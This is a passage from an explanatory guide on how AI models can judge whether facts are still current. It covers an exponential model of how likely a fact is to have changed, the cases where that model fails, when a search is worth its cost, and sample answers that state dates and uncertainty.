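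In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

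The experiment did not test dates, but it suggests that stating a doubt about the particular answer is more useful than giving a general notice. "I couldn't find a reading from today" is about as short as "Information may be out of date" and also gives the reader a reason to check.

### How likely a fact is to have changed

To decide when a date matters or a new search is worthwhile, a system needs an estimate of whether the fact has changed. The simplest model assumes that changes arrive at random but at a constant average rate, r. Divide the fact's age, a, into n short periods. The chance of no change in any one period is about 1 − ra/n, so the chance of no change in all of them is (1 − ra/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches:

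chance that the fact still holds = exp(−ra)

For a fact that changes once every two years on average, r is 0.5 per year. After six months, a is 0.5 years, and the chance that the fact has not changed is exp(−0.25), or about 78%.

| Average time between changes | Still holds after 1 day | After 6 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 2 years | 99.9% | 78% | 8% |
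| 20 years | over 99.9% | 98% | 78% |

The value 78% appears twice because it depends only on the ratio of the age to the average time between changes. Six months is a quarter of two years, and five years is a quarter of 20 years.

The formula can be rearranged to give a maximum age. To be at least 95% sure that a fact still holds, a system needs information no older than −ln(0.95)/r, which is about 37 days for a fact that changes every two years and about a year for one that changes every 20.

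It can also help a system decide whether to search. A search is worthwhile if

(1 − exp(−ra)) × cost of an outdated answer > cost of searching

Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of processing the results. If there is a 22% chance that the fact has changed, one cent is worth paying when an outdated answer would cost the user more than about 4.5 cents. Processing charges, waiting time and the chance that the search misses the new value all raise that threshold. But for most questions about prices, rules or people in office, an error would cost far more than a few cents.

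The formula fails when changes follow a schedule. A page from January 19, 2025 correctly named Joe Biden as US president but was out of date the next day. Assuming an average of one change every four years, the formula would still have given the page a 99.9% chance of being right on January 21. A system should use the known date of a handover, an election or a new edition instead of an average rate.

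It also fails when changes come in bursts. During the crash, a rate estimated from an ordinary week of trading would have made LUNA's price of $0.107 seem much safer than it was. Death tolls similarly change quickly in the days after a disaster and seldom years later.

Averaging rates of change across different kinds of facts causes another error. Suppose half the facts in a collection never change and the other half change once a year on average. The average rate is 0.5 per year, so the formula gives 8% as the share that will still hold after five years. The true figure is just over 50%, because the permanent facts are still correct. A system should therefore estimate separate rates for, say, a reservoir's level and its capacity.

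The question itself can change the odds. People often ask about something because they have heard news of it, as with Dick Cheney's death. If people are three times as likely to ask about a fact after it has changed, the 78% falls to:

0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 3 × 0.22) ≈ 54%

Finally, "still holds" needs a definition. A share price from 15 minutes ago is unlikely to be exactly right, but it may be within 1% of the current price, which is close enough for someone curious about a company but not for someone about to trade.

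An assistant should not print "78% likely to be current". Readers would take the figure for a measurement, but the rate used to calculate it is often a guess. The estimate is more useful internally, where a rough value is enough for the assistant to decide whether to run a search or add a date.

### Four sample answers

For example, at 13:50 on Friday, an assistant has a delayed price for a share whose last reported trade was at 10:02. It could write: "The last reported trade was at $50.00, at 10:02 New York time on Friday, December 4. Prices are delayed by at least 15 minutes, so I can't see any trades after 13:35." The answer needs both the time of the trade and the delay. A voice assistant could shorten this to "It was fifty dollars at two minutes past ten. Prices are delayed by at least fifteen minutes."

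At 15:20, an assistant has the weather office's 15:10 update, which moved a storm's expected arrival from 16:00 to 15:30. It could write: "Take shelter now. The weather office expects the storm at about 15:30, according to its 15:10 update. Keep checking its warnings, because the time may change again." The instruction comes first because the storm is expected in ten minutes. The answer leaves out the message's expiry time because that is not when the storm ends.

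If the assistant has only the original warning, it should still urge caution: "According to a warning sent at 14:00, the storm was expected at about 16:00. I couldn't check for an update, and the storm could arrive sooner, so get ready to take shelter now."

Suppose someone asks whether people should take beta blockers after a heart attack, and the search finds only a recommendation from 2015. The assistant could write: "The guidance I found is from 2015 and recommended them routinely. I couldn't confirm that it still applies, so it's best to check with your doctor or pharmacist before starting or stopping one." If the model has learned that the advice has changed for patients whose hearts pump normally, it should say so first. Giving only the year isn't enough here, because many readers won't know whether a medical guideline from 2015 is old.

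**An office-holder.** If someone asks who the pope is and a search has just confirmed the answer, "Leo XIV, since May 2025" is enough. The start date helps a reader who remembers Francis see why the answer has changed. If the search fails and the model's training data end in June 2026, it should write, "Leo XIV was pope as of June 2026, but I couldn't check for anything more recent."
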